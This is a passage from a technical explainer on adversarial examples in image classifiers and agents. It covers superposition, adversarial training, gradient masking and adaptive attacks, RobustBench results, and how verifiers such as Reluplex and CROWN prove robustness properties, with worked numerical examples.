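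These networks differ in many other ways, and nobody had trained any of them specifically to reduce this number, so the comparison cannot show that reducing it would make a network robust. Experiments that deliberately vary the number of inputs test the geometric view more directly. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that the number of inputs had an effect on image data sets built for this test.

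### Superposition

Other researchers look for the cause in how a network stores information. In this account, a feature is a direction in the network's internal values that represents some property of the input. A layer with 20 units can fit only 20 directions at right angles to each other, so if it has to represent 100 features, some must overlap. This is called superposition. It works because ordinary inputs activate few features at once, so the features seldom interfere with each other.

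An attacker can activate many overlapping features at once. Suppose 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05. Activating one of them by 0.1 moves the target by only 0.005, but activating all of them by 0.1 moves it by 0.5. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated such attacks on very small networks in 2022. Gorton and Lewis extended that work at the interpretability company Goodfire in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025).

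Gorton and Lewis trained 30 small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units, and controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature was active. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, and training the networks on attacks reduced both vulnerability and superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image network, a strong attack raised the number of active features in the last stage from about 126 to 351. But that count depends on a second network trained to pick out the features, and nobody can yet adjust superposition directly in a real network to test whether its robustness changes. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that there may be other causes.

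In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues designed a task in which they could calculate the true class of every altered input. When the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, it stored each class separately, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks produced an adversarial example. When it had fewer dimensions, its representations of the classes overlapped, and the attacks closely matched the directions predicted from the overlaps.

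They explain more specifically than earlier work why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs are uncorrelated, networks trained from different random starting points arrange their features differently, and only 5 percent of attacks transfer. Strong correlations lead the networks to almost the same arrangement, and 98 percent of attacks transfer.

The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. When Stevinson and colleagues forced a CIFAR-10 network to pass everything through two dimensions before choosing among ten classes, overlaps between the classes predicted the pattern of an attack with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. The best fit came from the least realistic network, since accuracy was only 58.7 percent with two dimensions and 89.3 percent with ten. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to cause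 adversarial examples.

### The price of robustness in accuracy

An ordinary CIFAR-10 network classifies about 95 percent of unaltered test images correctly. The one that Mądry and colleagues trained against attacks classified 87.3 percent of them correctly. Many researchers have reported similar losses, and two of the explanations above account for them. If some fragile features are useful, a network that stops using them loses real information, and if robust networks need more separation between their features, a network of the same size can hold fewer features.

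Training against attacks can make a network more robust without reducing its accuracy on normal inputs. When Goodfellow and colleagues added attacked digits to the training of a maxout network on MNIST, its error rate on normal digits fell from 0.94 to 0.84 percent. A larger network trained in this way reached 0.78 percent, and its error rate under the one-step attack was 17.9 percent, down from 89.4. Ilyas and colleagues also describe an artificial problem in which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Ordinary training on this problem produces an accurate but fragile classifier, and only training against attacks produces one that is both accurate and robust.

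Making a network robust to one kind of change can also lower its accuracy on another. Ford and colleagues found that training against attacks improved a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on noisy and blurred images but lowered it from 85.7 to 55.3 percent on images with severely altered contrast.

More data should help, because networks that are robust on their training images are often less robust on new ones. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noisy images until it classified 99.9 percent of them correctly, but it got only 77.5 percent of new images with the same noise right. Gorton and Lewis list extra unlabelled images among the known ways to reduce the trade-off. Computing power is also a constraint, because training against a seven-step attack needs about eight gradient calculations per update instead of one.

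The 2017 CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 45.8 percent accuracy under attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness steps. A 2023 network, one of the strongest in the comparison by Salvatore and colleagues, keeps 71 percent within the same limit, against a stronger set of attacks. People have little trouble with the altered pictures, and Salvatore and colleagues judge that networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision after a decade of work.

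### The same weakness in agents

Agents that act in an environment have this weakness too. To find simple mazes where navigation agents fail, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues, in *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, searched over settings of the environment instead of pixels. They looked for the mazes where the agent earned the lowest reward, and the search needed only that reward, not gradients. Kohli and colleagues report that the agents still failed at a high rate after the researchers removed many of the walls, which should have made the mazes easier, so the failures can't be explained by the mazes being too hard.

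Rare failures are harder to find because thousands of successful runs give no guidance on where to search. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind studied related but weaker agents, which fail more often. From these they learned a function that predicts which situations are dangerous, and then tested the strong agent mainly in those. The method corrects for this selection, so the estimated failure rate remains unbiased. On a simulated humanoid and a driving simulator, it found catastrophic failures and estimated their frequency in minutes to hours, while random testing needed days.

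Wang and colleagues trained opponents that exploit weaknesses in superhuman Go programs, although Go should be an easier case. The best programs play far better than any human, the game is adversarial by nature, and a move that is strong against a clever opponent does no harm against a weak one. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes three attempts to fix these weaknesses in the program KataGo. One replaced its convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the network's design was at fault.

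The researchers had the modest aim of building a program that makes no mistakes a human could easily correct, and that no opponent trained with little computing power can beat reliably. One defended version withstood the original attack. The researchers then trained the attacker further, using 8 percent of the computing power used for the defence, and it won again with a slight variation on its old strategy.

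### What brittleness implies about competence

A brittle system can still have learned its task. The fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues isolated predict the correct class of new images, so a network that uses them has learned something true about the data. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed the labels that machines would give to adversarial images. For most of the images, their guesses were well above chance, so some of these errors may be less strange than they look. The Go programs are also stronger than human players against normal opponents.

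Brittleness shows that a network's skill on typical inputs is not evidence of skill on unusual ones, even when the skill is superhuman and the unusual inputs look easy. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet network on noisy pictures, then on the same pictures after JPEG compression, which made changes a person can hardly see. Compression reduced accuracy from 57 to 10 percent, and the network's label for one picture changed from space shuttle to submarine.

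A successful attack also does not show how often a system will fail in normal use. Nakkiran's images fool one network and almost no other, and random sampling almost never produced the mazes that defeated DeepMind's agents. To learn the failure rate, a developer has to estimate it separately for a stated source of inputs, as Uesato and colleagues did.

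## Defences against adversarial examples and how they are tested

Goodfellow and colleagues found that training a network on images altered by their one-step attack helped it classify such images correctly. Mądry and colleagues developed this into a general method in 2017, and the most robust image classifiers still use it.

### Adversarial training

Where ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training examples, adversarial training counts each example at its worst. If θ stands for the weights, x for a training input, y for its correct class and δ for a permitted change, the aim is to

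choose θ to minimise the average of [the largest loss(θ, x + δ, y) over all permitted δ]

For each example, an attack searches for the permitted change that gives the current network the largest loss, and training lowers the average of these losses. Mądry and colleagues point out that if the loss is small for every permitted change, no permitted change can fool the network on those examples. They approximate the largest loss with projected gradient descent because nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so the guarantee depends on how close the attack comes to the true maximum.

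On CIFAR-10, one training step went like this:

1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Move each image to a random point in its perturbation set, with ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale.
3. Hold the weights fixed and run seven steps of projected gradient descent, each of size 2, to raise the loss.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the altered images, and move the weights a small step to lower it.
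5. Throw the altered images away. When the same photographs come up again, attack them afresh, because the network has changed.

A copy of the small example network shows the difference from ordinary training. The score of B is ReLU(u1·x1 + u2·x2), and training adjusts only u1 and u2, which start at their earlier values of 1 and −1. The loss is the negative of the margin, the step size is 1, the training input is (0.3, 0) and ε is 0.3.

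An ordinary training step uses the slopes at (0.3, 0). Since x2 is zero there, u2 has no effect on the score, so the step lowers u1 to 0.7 and leaves u2 unchanged. The old attack, which moves the input to (0.3, −0.3), still works because the margin there rises only from −0.1 to −0.01. An adversarial training step uses the slopes at (0.3, −0.3), where both weights affect the score. It changes u1 to 0.7 and u2 to −0.7, which raises the margin at that point to 0.08. No other point in the square has a lower margin, so this single step makes the tiny network robust at ε = 0.3.

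Changing a network's weights can change which input produces the highest loss. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, shows that for smooth functions the gradient at the current worst input still gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because networks with ReLUs are not smooth everywhere and the attack finds only an approximate maximum. In the experiments, though, the loss on attacked images fell steadily.

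Adversarial training needs a larger network as well as eight times the computation for each update. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against a strong attack, the networks gave the same answer for every image. Networks trained against a weak attack, which changed each image in one large step, learned to handle that narrow family of images but had no resistance to projected gradient descent.

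The first results were much better on handwritten digits than on CIFAR-10. With ε = 0.3, a one-step attack cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.2 to 6.4 percent. The adversarially trained network classified 98.8 percent of unaltered digits correctly, 95.6 percent after the one-step attack, and 89.3 percent after an attack with 100 steps and 20 random starts. Its accuracy dropped sharply when ε rose slightly above 0.3, the value used in training.

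### What a failed attack shows

The number everyone would like to know is the true worst-case accuracy: the share of test images that a network classifies correctly at every point of the perturbation set. A successful attack proves that an image does not belong in that share. A failed attack shows only that this attack, with these settings, found nothing. Robust accuracy counts every image on which the attacks failed, so it can be too high but never too low. Where proofs exist, they limit the true figure from the other side:

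certified accuracy ≤ true worst-case accuracy ≤ robust accuracy

One CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, has both a lower and an upper bound on robust accuracy. Proofs guarantee that the network classifies 32.24 percent of the test images correctly under any allowed perturbation, and it classifies 32.64 percent correctly when attacked, so its true robust accuracy lies within that 0.4-point range. The same network classifies only 44.73 percent of unmodified images correctly. Most entries have no proved figure, so their reported robust accuracy is only an upper bound.

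All the errors in such a test therefore favour the defence. A researcher who attacks their own defence half-heartedly gets a better result than one who attacks it well, and this can happen in good faith.

### Hidden gradients

Many defences have looked strong because they made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the failures. Suppose a developer rounds x1 and x2 to the nearest tenth before passing them to the original example network. A tiny change to the input now almost never changes the output, so the gradient at (0.3, 0) is zero and a gradient attack that starts there never moves. A tester who relied on that attack would report no failure at ε = 0.3, even though the network still classifies (0.3, −0.3) as B.

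An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out, attack the plain network, and give the resulting input to the network with rounding. This is an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. Researchers call the underlying problem gradient masking or obfuscated gradients, and it has other sources besides rounding. Random changes to the input can make a gradient computed on one run misleading on the next. A network whose outputs are pushed to extreme values can produce gradients so small that the computer stores them as zero.

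*Obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security* (2018), by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, examined nine defences accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the paper's attacks defeated six of these completely and the other partly. The same year, *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, by Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, used attacks that need no gradients to reduce the accuracy of several published defences to nearly zero. Kohli and colleagues, from the same DeepMind group, wrote in 2019 that many models that appear robust against weak adversaries have essentially 0 percent accuracy against stronger ones.

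In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past all thirteen defences they examined, even though the designers had tried to test them adaptively. One of these defences, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. The RobustBench list gives one version an accuracy of 18.50 percent against the standard attacks and 7.40 percent after a more persistent search. An adaptive attack reduced a different version's accuracy to 0.16 percent.

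### Standard attacks and the RobustBench leaderboard

Designing a new attack for every defence is slow, and the results are hard to compare. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, is a fixed suite of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their step size automatically, one looks for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify the image, and one is a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it.

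Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues demonstrate two of the four attacks on a small scale in *RobustBench*. An adversarially trained network from 2019 classified 46 of 50 images correctly before the attacks. The first attack fooled it on 19 of those, and the second fooled it on one of the remaining 27. The network still classified 26 of the 50 images (52 percent) correctly, compared with 58 percent under plain projected gradient descent.

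A fixed suite can miss failures that an adaptive attack would find, so the leaderboard restricts which defences may enter. A defence must generally have non-zero gradients, and it may not use randomness or run an optimisation loop on each input. Croce and colleagues explain that defences which break these rules often just make gradient attacks harder. The researchers also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, and they record the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each defence.

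Those submissions have mattered most for networks with a component added to improve robustness. One such component, MeanSparse, filters out small variations in a network's internal values. Another, a neural ODE block, replaces part of the network with a differential equation.

| Component added to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network | AutoAttack | Best known attack | Same network without the component |
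|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, largest network | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, smaller network | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Neural ODE block | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |

In all three cases, the component seemed to raise the score by one to five points. When the attack accounted for the component, the network did slightly worse than it had without the component. Plain adversarially trained networks have held up much better. Where the list gives a second evaluation for such a network, the score falls by at most 0.13 points, although many of those evaluations came from the original papers.

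The bottom of the list is also instructive. Two defences from major conferences in 2019 and 2020 keep 0.28 and 0.26 percent.

### The multi-resolution ensemble

In *Ensemble everything everywhere* (August 2024), Fort and Lakshminarayanan, both at Google DeepMind, proposed a defence that needed no adversarial training. They took inspiration from the human eye, which constantly makes small movements, so people never judge an object from one fixed picture.

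The defence makes four copies of each image, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, and adds random noise, shifts, and small changes of contrast and colour. It then scales the copies back up and stacks them into a single input. Small classifiers also predict a label from each of several intermediate layers of the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that when an attack causes the final layer to classify a picture of a dog as a car, the earlier layers often still classify it as a dog.

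A rule called CrossMax combines these guesses. Suppose three layers give dog and car the scores (3, 1), (2, 1) and (0, 20). A plain average favours car, because one badly fooled layer outweighs the other two. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score, which gives (0, −2), (0, −1) and (−20, 0). It then subtracts the highest remaining value for each class, which is zero for both here. Finally, it takes a middling value for each class instead of the average. Using the median here gives dog 0 and car −1, so dog wins.

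Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48 percent on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, both at ε = 8/255 under AutoAttack. Adding some adversarial training raised these figures to about 78 and 51 percent, which would have been records. When they altered an image to make the network classify it as a cat, the changes also looked like a cat to people, as they tend to with robust networks.

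Two groups then attacked the defence separately and later combined their findings in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann et al., 2024). They first checked whether the original test was reliable by plotting the loss around an image. The surface was too spiky for an attack to make progress by following the slope, but it became much smoother when they turned off the randomness.

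They also tested the attack itself by retraining the network's last layer so that every input was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then running the original attack. It found one in only 60 percent of cases, so its failure to find adversarial examples in other tests is weak evidence that none exist.

Their own attack used known techniques. CrossMax obscured the gradient, so they replaced it with a plain average, attacked that version, and tested the resulting images on the real defence. They handled the randomness by averaging the gradient over up to 100 random draws at each step, a technique called expectation over transformation.

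| Attack (each row from the fourth onwards adds to the one above) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack a version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Average over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging, a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Even plain projected gradient descent beat AutoAttack here, probably because 500 steps partly compensate for the randomness. The numbers come from 100 test images and ten runs on the version that Fort and Lakshminarayanan had released, because the larger and adversarially trained networks behind the 72 and 78 percent figures were not public. The fall from 62 to 11 percent is still far too large to be sampling error, and it came from the features that were supposed to provide the robustness.

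In the first version of their report, the attackers chained several attack stages together but mistakenly measured each stage's change from the previous stage's output instead of the original image. Some changes were therefore up to ten times larger than the rules allowed. Those results were invalid because images outside the perturbation set can't be used to measure accuracy inside it. Fort found the bug, and in the corrected version one program saves the attacked images and a separate program checks them.

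Zhang and colleagues write that all defences tested only by attack have eventually been broken, except those that use adversarial training. They add that breaking one now takes only thorough use of existing ideas. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) found the weakness of random defences again in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*. They tested a 2025 defence that classifies images using the internal values of a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise. The defence relies heavily on fresh random noise, and its robust accuracy dropped substantially when the attack averaged over that noise.

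### Current scores

The table gives results at the usual limits of 8 brightness steps out of 255 for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet. The leaderboard figures date from April and May 2026.

| Network | Data | Accuracy on ordinary images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | CIFAR-10 | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| 2017 method of Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Huang and colleagues, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 95.13% | 72.03% |
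| Leader on RobustBench, 2024 | CIFAR-10 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Ordinary training | ImageNet | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| Leader on RobustBench | ImageNet | 78.62% | 59.68% |

UCSC-VLAA's *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports a higher ImageNet result that is not on the leaderboard, with 71.0 percent robust accuracy and 83.9 percent on ordinary images. The network is very large and was trained on about a billion web images before ImageNet. The project's summary table does not give ε, but it is presumably the same 4/255, since the claimed improvement of 11.4 points matches the gap from an earlier leaderboard record of 59.56 percent.

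Huang and colleagues tested their 2026 network with AutoAttack, but no one has independently tested it with an adaptive attack. However, AutoAttack has been most reliable for networks like this one, which use plain adversarial training and add no extra step when classifying an image. The network's accuracy under attack is 91.74 percent when each pixel may change by 2 steps instead of 8, so most of its remaining failures require fairly large changes.

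Much of the progress since 2017 came from more training images. Adversarial training often overfits, so that robustness on new images gets worse while the training loss keeps improving. Adding images generated by a diffusion model reduces this overfitting. In comparisons that Huang and colleagues collected, networks of similar size reached a robust accuracy of 55.27 percent with no synthetic images, 63.35 percent with one million and 67.31 percent with twenty million. The current leader is a larger network that used 300 million. Huang and colleagues also trained a classifier's internal values to resemble the diffusion model's, which raised robust accuracy from 71.31 to 72.03 percent with the same 50 million images.

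How much ordinary accuracy robust models lose depends on what they are compared with. The 2026 network does slightly better on unaltered CIFAR-10 images than the ordinary network in the table, but it was trained on millions of extra images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with the best ordinary classifiers, which reach 99.5 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 91.0 percent on ImageNet. The ten most robust models fell short by an average of 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.1 on ImageNet. Part of that gap exists because the best ordinary classifiers also have better designs. Across all the robust ImageNet models, the average gap was 17.9 points against the best classifier but 8.5 against an ordinary network of the same design. Bunzel also notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

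A score of 100 percent is not the right target either. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, the team behind the CIFAR-10 leader, showed people the images that AutoAttack had produced. People got about 90 percent right, because roughly one image in ten had changed so much that its old label no longer fitted. The team also extrapolated from their own training runs and estimated that existing methods would level off near the same 90 percent. Matching people would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

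## How a program proves a property of a neural network

With ε = 0.2, the one-step attack lowered the example network's margin to 0.1, and the answer stayed correct, but some other point in the square might have a lower margin. Instead of searching for such a point, a verifier calculates a number that the margin cannot fall below anywhere in the perturbation set. If that number is positive, the network is correct on every input in the set.

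The quantity that both sides are after is the worst-case margin:

m* = the smallest value of m(x′) over all x′ in the perturbation set

The network is robust on the set exactly when m* is positive. Any input x′ that an attacker tries gives an upper bound on m*, and a verifier supplies a lower bound L:

L ≤ m* ≤ m(x′)

With more than two classes, the margin is the smallest of several differences, one for each wrong class, so a digit classifier has nine. A verifier can bound them one at a time. To prove a specification of the form "if P(x) then Q(f(x))", the verifier similarly has to show that no input x makes P(x) true and Q(f(x)) false.

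### Three possible answers

A verifier can finish in three ways:

- **Proved.** The lower bound L is positive, so the property holds.
- **Counterexample.** The program has found an input in the set with a margin of zero or less, and anyone can confirm it by running the network once.
- **Unknown.** L is zero or negative but no counterexample has turned up, or time has run out.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a definite answer. Either is easy to achieve alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound, and one that tries random inputs for an hour and then answers "proved" always gives a definite answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes SobolBox, which resembles the second program but searches more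 carefully. It samples a network's outputs, searches around the highest and lowest ones, and reports that a property holds if the range it found contains no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound".

Completeness comes with no promise about how long an answer will take, and for neural networks that matters a great deal.

### Why the exact question is hard

Without ReLUs, the margin would be a weighted sum of the inputs, and the fast gradient sign method would find its minimum in one step. Each ReLU, however, has two states: active when it receives a positive number and inactive when it receives a negative one. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is linear again, and linear programming, a standard and fast method, finds the smallest margin among the allowed inputs that produce those states.

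The example network has two ReLUs and therefore four cases. At ε = 0.2, x1 lies between 0.1 and 0.5 and x2 between −0.2 and 0.2.

| x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | Margin in this case | Smallest value in the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive or zero | positive or zero | 2·x2 + 0.5 | 0.1 |
| negative or zero | positive or zero | x2 − x1 + 0.5 | 0.1 |
| positive or zero | negative or zero | x1 + x2 + 0.5 | 0.7 |
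| negative or zero | negative or zero | 0.5 | no such point |

The true minimum is 0.1, so the network is robust at ε = 0.2 and the attack had reached a worst point. This is a complete proof, but the number of cases doubles with every ReLU. A network with 300 ReLUs has 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90.

A cleverer method can usually skip most of the cases, but probably not every time, because *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the problem is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every ReLU network would also give fast methods for a huge family of other problems. Most computer scientists doubt that such methods exist.

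Their argument turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause at once. Write true as 1 and false as 0, so that "not c" becomes 1 − c. For a clause with parts q1, q2 and q3, one ReLU computes

1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

For each clause in a 3-SAT puzzle, the network computes a value that is 1 if at least one of the clause's three parts is true and 0 if all three are false. It then adds the values for all n clauses. The property "the total is always less than n" fails exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a complete verifier for ReLU networks can also solve 3-SAT.

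One gap remains, because a network's inputs can take values between 0 and 1. Two more ReLUs per variable can compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which on that range is zero only at 0 and at 1, and the specification can demand that it be zero. (The expression that Katz and colleagues printed for this purpose does not exclude the values in between. Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof in 2021, in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*.)

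NP-hardness describes the worst case, and networks used in practice may be easier to verify. Tools can handle even some networks built from logic puzzles. One benchmark in the 2026 competition encodes 100 random 3-SAT puzzles, with up to 100 variables each, as ReLU networks, and Ladner and colleagues report that four tools solved all of them.

### Exact solving

Katz and colleagues, then at Stanford, built Reluplex to put off the case-by-case work as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear programming.

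1. Represent each ReLU by two variables, the number going in and the number coming out.
2. Write the network's weighted sums as linear equations, and write the perturbation set and the failure being sought as limits on the variables.
3. Use the simplex method to find values that satisfy the equations and limits. For the moment, ignore the rule that connects the two sides of each ReLU.
4. Pick a ReLU whose two values disagree and change one of them to fit. If this breaks an equation or a limit elsewhere, repair that too.
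5. If the same ReLU has needed five repairs, split the problem in two, with that ReLU active in one half and inactive in the other.
6. Stop when all the values agree, which gives a counterexample, or when every branch ends in a contradiction, which gives a proof.

A simplified run on the example network shows how repairs can make splitting unnecessary. With ε = 0.3, a counterexample exists, and the program searches for a margin of zero or less. At (0.3, 0), both ReLUs have an input and output of 0.3, and the margin is 0.5. Raising the second ReLU's output to 0.8 reduces the margin to zero, but that ReLU's input is still 0.3. Moving the input point to (0.5, −0.3) raises the ReLU's input to 0.8. The first ReLU now has an input of 0.2 but still an output of 0.3, so the program lowers its output to 0.2. Both ReLUs' outputs are now correct for their inputs and the margin is −0.1, so (0.5, −0.3)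 is a counterexample.

Reluplex also keeps tightening the bounds on each variable. If the bounds show that a ReLU's input is always positive or always negative, the ReLU's state is fixed and the program doesn't need to split on it. Katz and colleagues found that after splits on about a tenth of the ReLUs, the bounds often fixed the states of all the others. When a branch ends in a contradiction, the program finds the split that caused it, which may be several levels up, and abandons everything below that split.

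The other main exact method, mixed-integer programming, gives each ReLU a switch s that must be either 0 or 1. If z goes in, y comes out, and z is known to lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then four linear conditions describe the ReLU exactly:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·s, y ≤ z − l·(1 − s)

The constraints force y = z when s = 1 and y = 0 when s = 0. A general-purpose optimisation program can then search for a solution, choosing the order in which it tries the switches. Tight values of l and u help a great deal, because a ReLU whose limits are both positive or both negative needs no switch.

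Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about collision-avoidance networks, with a limit of four hours per question. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, solved three in about a second each and ran out of time on the other five. Its logs showed that those five were the ones where it had to split the problem into cases. Of four general logic solvers, two solved two questions each and two solved none. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

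### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Those networks came from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored the system's advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so they explored neural networks that approximate the table in less than three megabytes. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each has 300 ReLUs in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Each network scores the possible advice, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests cannot rule out a bad answer in an encounter they didn't include.

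Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, some on nearly all the networks and some on a single one.

| Property | Networks | Outcome | Time on settled questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant and much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timeouts | 110 hours |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
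| Intruder directly ahead: the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 for each | all proved | 11 hours |
| Consistent advice in a particular region (six properties) | 1 for each | 4 proved, 1 violated, 1 timeout | 100 hours |

Reluplex was tested on 171 pairings of a network with a property. It proved the property in 130 of them, found counterexamples in 36 and ran out of time on five. Checking the first property across 41 networks took about 1.5 million splits, far fewer than 2^300. The average depth of nested splits never exceeded 69.

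The 35 networks that violated the second property were behaving acceptably. They are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so when that advice was to turn, a network may rate "clear of conflict" worst even if the intruder is far away. The engineers had specified a stricter property than they needed. The remaining violation was a real fault. With a large vertical separation and "weak left" as the previous advice, the network should have produced "clear of conflict" or "weak left", but Reluplex found an input for which it produced neither. Simulations had already shown signs of this disagreement with the lookup table, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

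The time needed to prove robustness grows quickly with ε. Around one input point, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 alters the advice, 221 seconds for 0.025 and about four hours for 0.1. A larger set of inputs leaves more ReLUs undecided, so Reluplex has more cases to rule out. Katz and colleagues used ordinary computer arithmetic for speed and monitored the rounding errors, which kept those errors small but did not guarantee soundness.

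### Interval bounds

If the exact minimum takes too long to compute, a lower bound may be enough. The fastest way to get one is to pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Each input starts with its permitted range. For a weighted sum, the lowest possible value combines the lowest values of the inputs with positive weights and the highest values of those with negative weights, and the highest possible value does the reverse. A ReLU raises any negative end of its range to zero. One pass gives a range for every unit and takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

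At ε = 0.1, both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie between 0.1 and 0.5 in the example network. The margin is the first ReLU minus the second, plus 0.5, so it is at least 0.1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.1. This proves that the margin is positive at every point in the square, which checking the four corners did not.

At ε = 0.2, both sums lie between −0.1 and 0.7, so both ReLUs put out something between 0 and 0.7. The lower bound is

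0 − 0.7 + 0.5 = −0.2

which proves nothing, although the true minimum is 0.1. The trouble is that the bound combines two things that cannot happen together. The first ReLU puts out zero only if x1 + x2 is zero or less. The second puts out 0.7 only at the corner (0.5, −0.2), where x1 + x2 is 0.3. Interval bounds keep a range for each unit and forget that all the units depend on the same inputs. Each further layer adds impossible combinations of its own, so on a deep network the final range is often too wide to be of any use, unless developers have trained the network to keep its interval bounds tight.

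### Linear relaxation

A better bound keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. ReLUs get in the way because they are not linear, so the verifier traps each one between two straight lines. Suppose z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The line through the two ends of the graph is never below it, and any line through the origin with a slope a between 0 and 1 is never above it:

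a·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

The region between the lines is called a relaxation because it contains every input-output pair the ReLU can produce, plus some it cannot. Allowing the switches in a mixed-integer program to take any value between 0 and 1 gives the same upper line, so the relaxation is the exact problem without its hardest requirement, that each switch be exactly 0 or 1.

At ε = 0.2, l is −0.1 and u is 0.7 for both ReLUs, and the upper line is 0.875z + 0.0875. The margin subtracts the second ReLU, so a lower bound on the margin uses the upper line there. It adds the first, so it uses a lower line there, and 0.875z is a good choice. Then

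m ≥ 0.875·(x1 + x2) − 0.875·(x1 − x2) − 0.0875 + 0.5 = 1.75·x2 + 0.4125

The two x1 terms cancel, which can't happen with interval bounds because those bounds no longer contain x1. The right-hand side has a minimum of 0.0625, at x2 = −0.2. Because this is positive, the network is robust at ε = 0.2, and we can show this without case analysis.

The CROWN family of verifiers applies this idea to deep networks. A CROWN verifier writes the margin as a weighted sum of the last layer's outputs and replaces each ReLU with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its weight. It then substitutes the weighted sums from the layer before and repeats this back to the inputs. The result is a linear function of the inputs, and the verifier finds its minimum over the perturbation set by choosing one end of each input's range. The method also needs l and u for every ReLU, which it can obtain by treating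 each unit as the output in turn. It can handle other activation functions if given suitable lines.

The slope a can be chosen freely, and the choice changes the lower bound. In the example, a = 0 gives −0.2, the same as interval bounds, while a = 1 gives 0.05 and a = 0.875 gives 0.0625, the best possible. A variant called α-CROWN improves the slopes of all the ReLUs together by following the gradient of the lower bound, much as an attack follows the gradient of the margin. It may miss the best slopes, just as an attack may miss the worst input, but every set of slopes gives a valid bound, so stopping early can make the answer "unknown" but not wrong.

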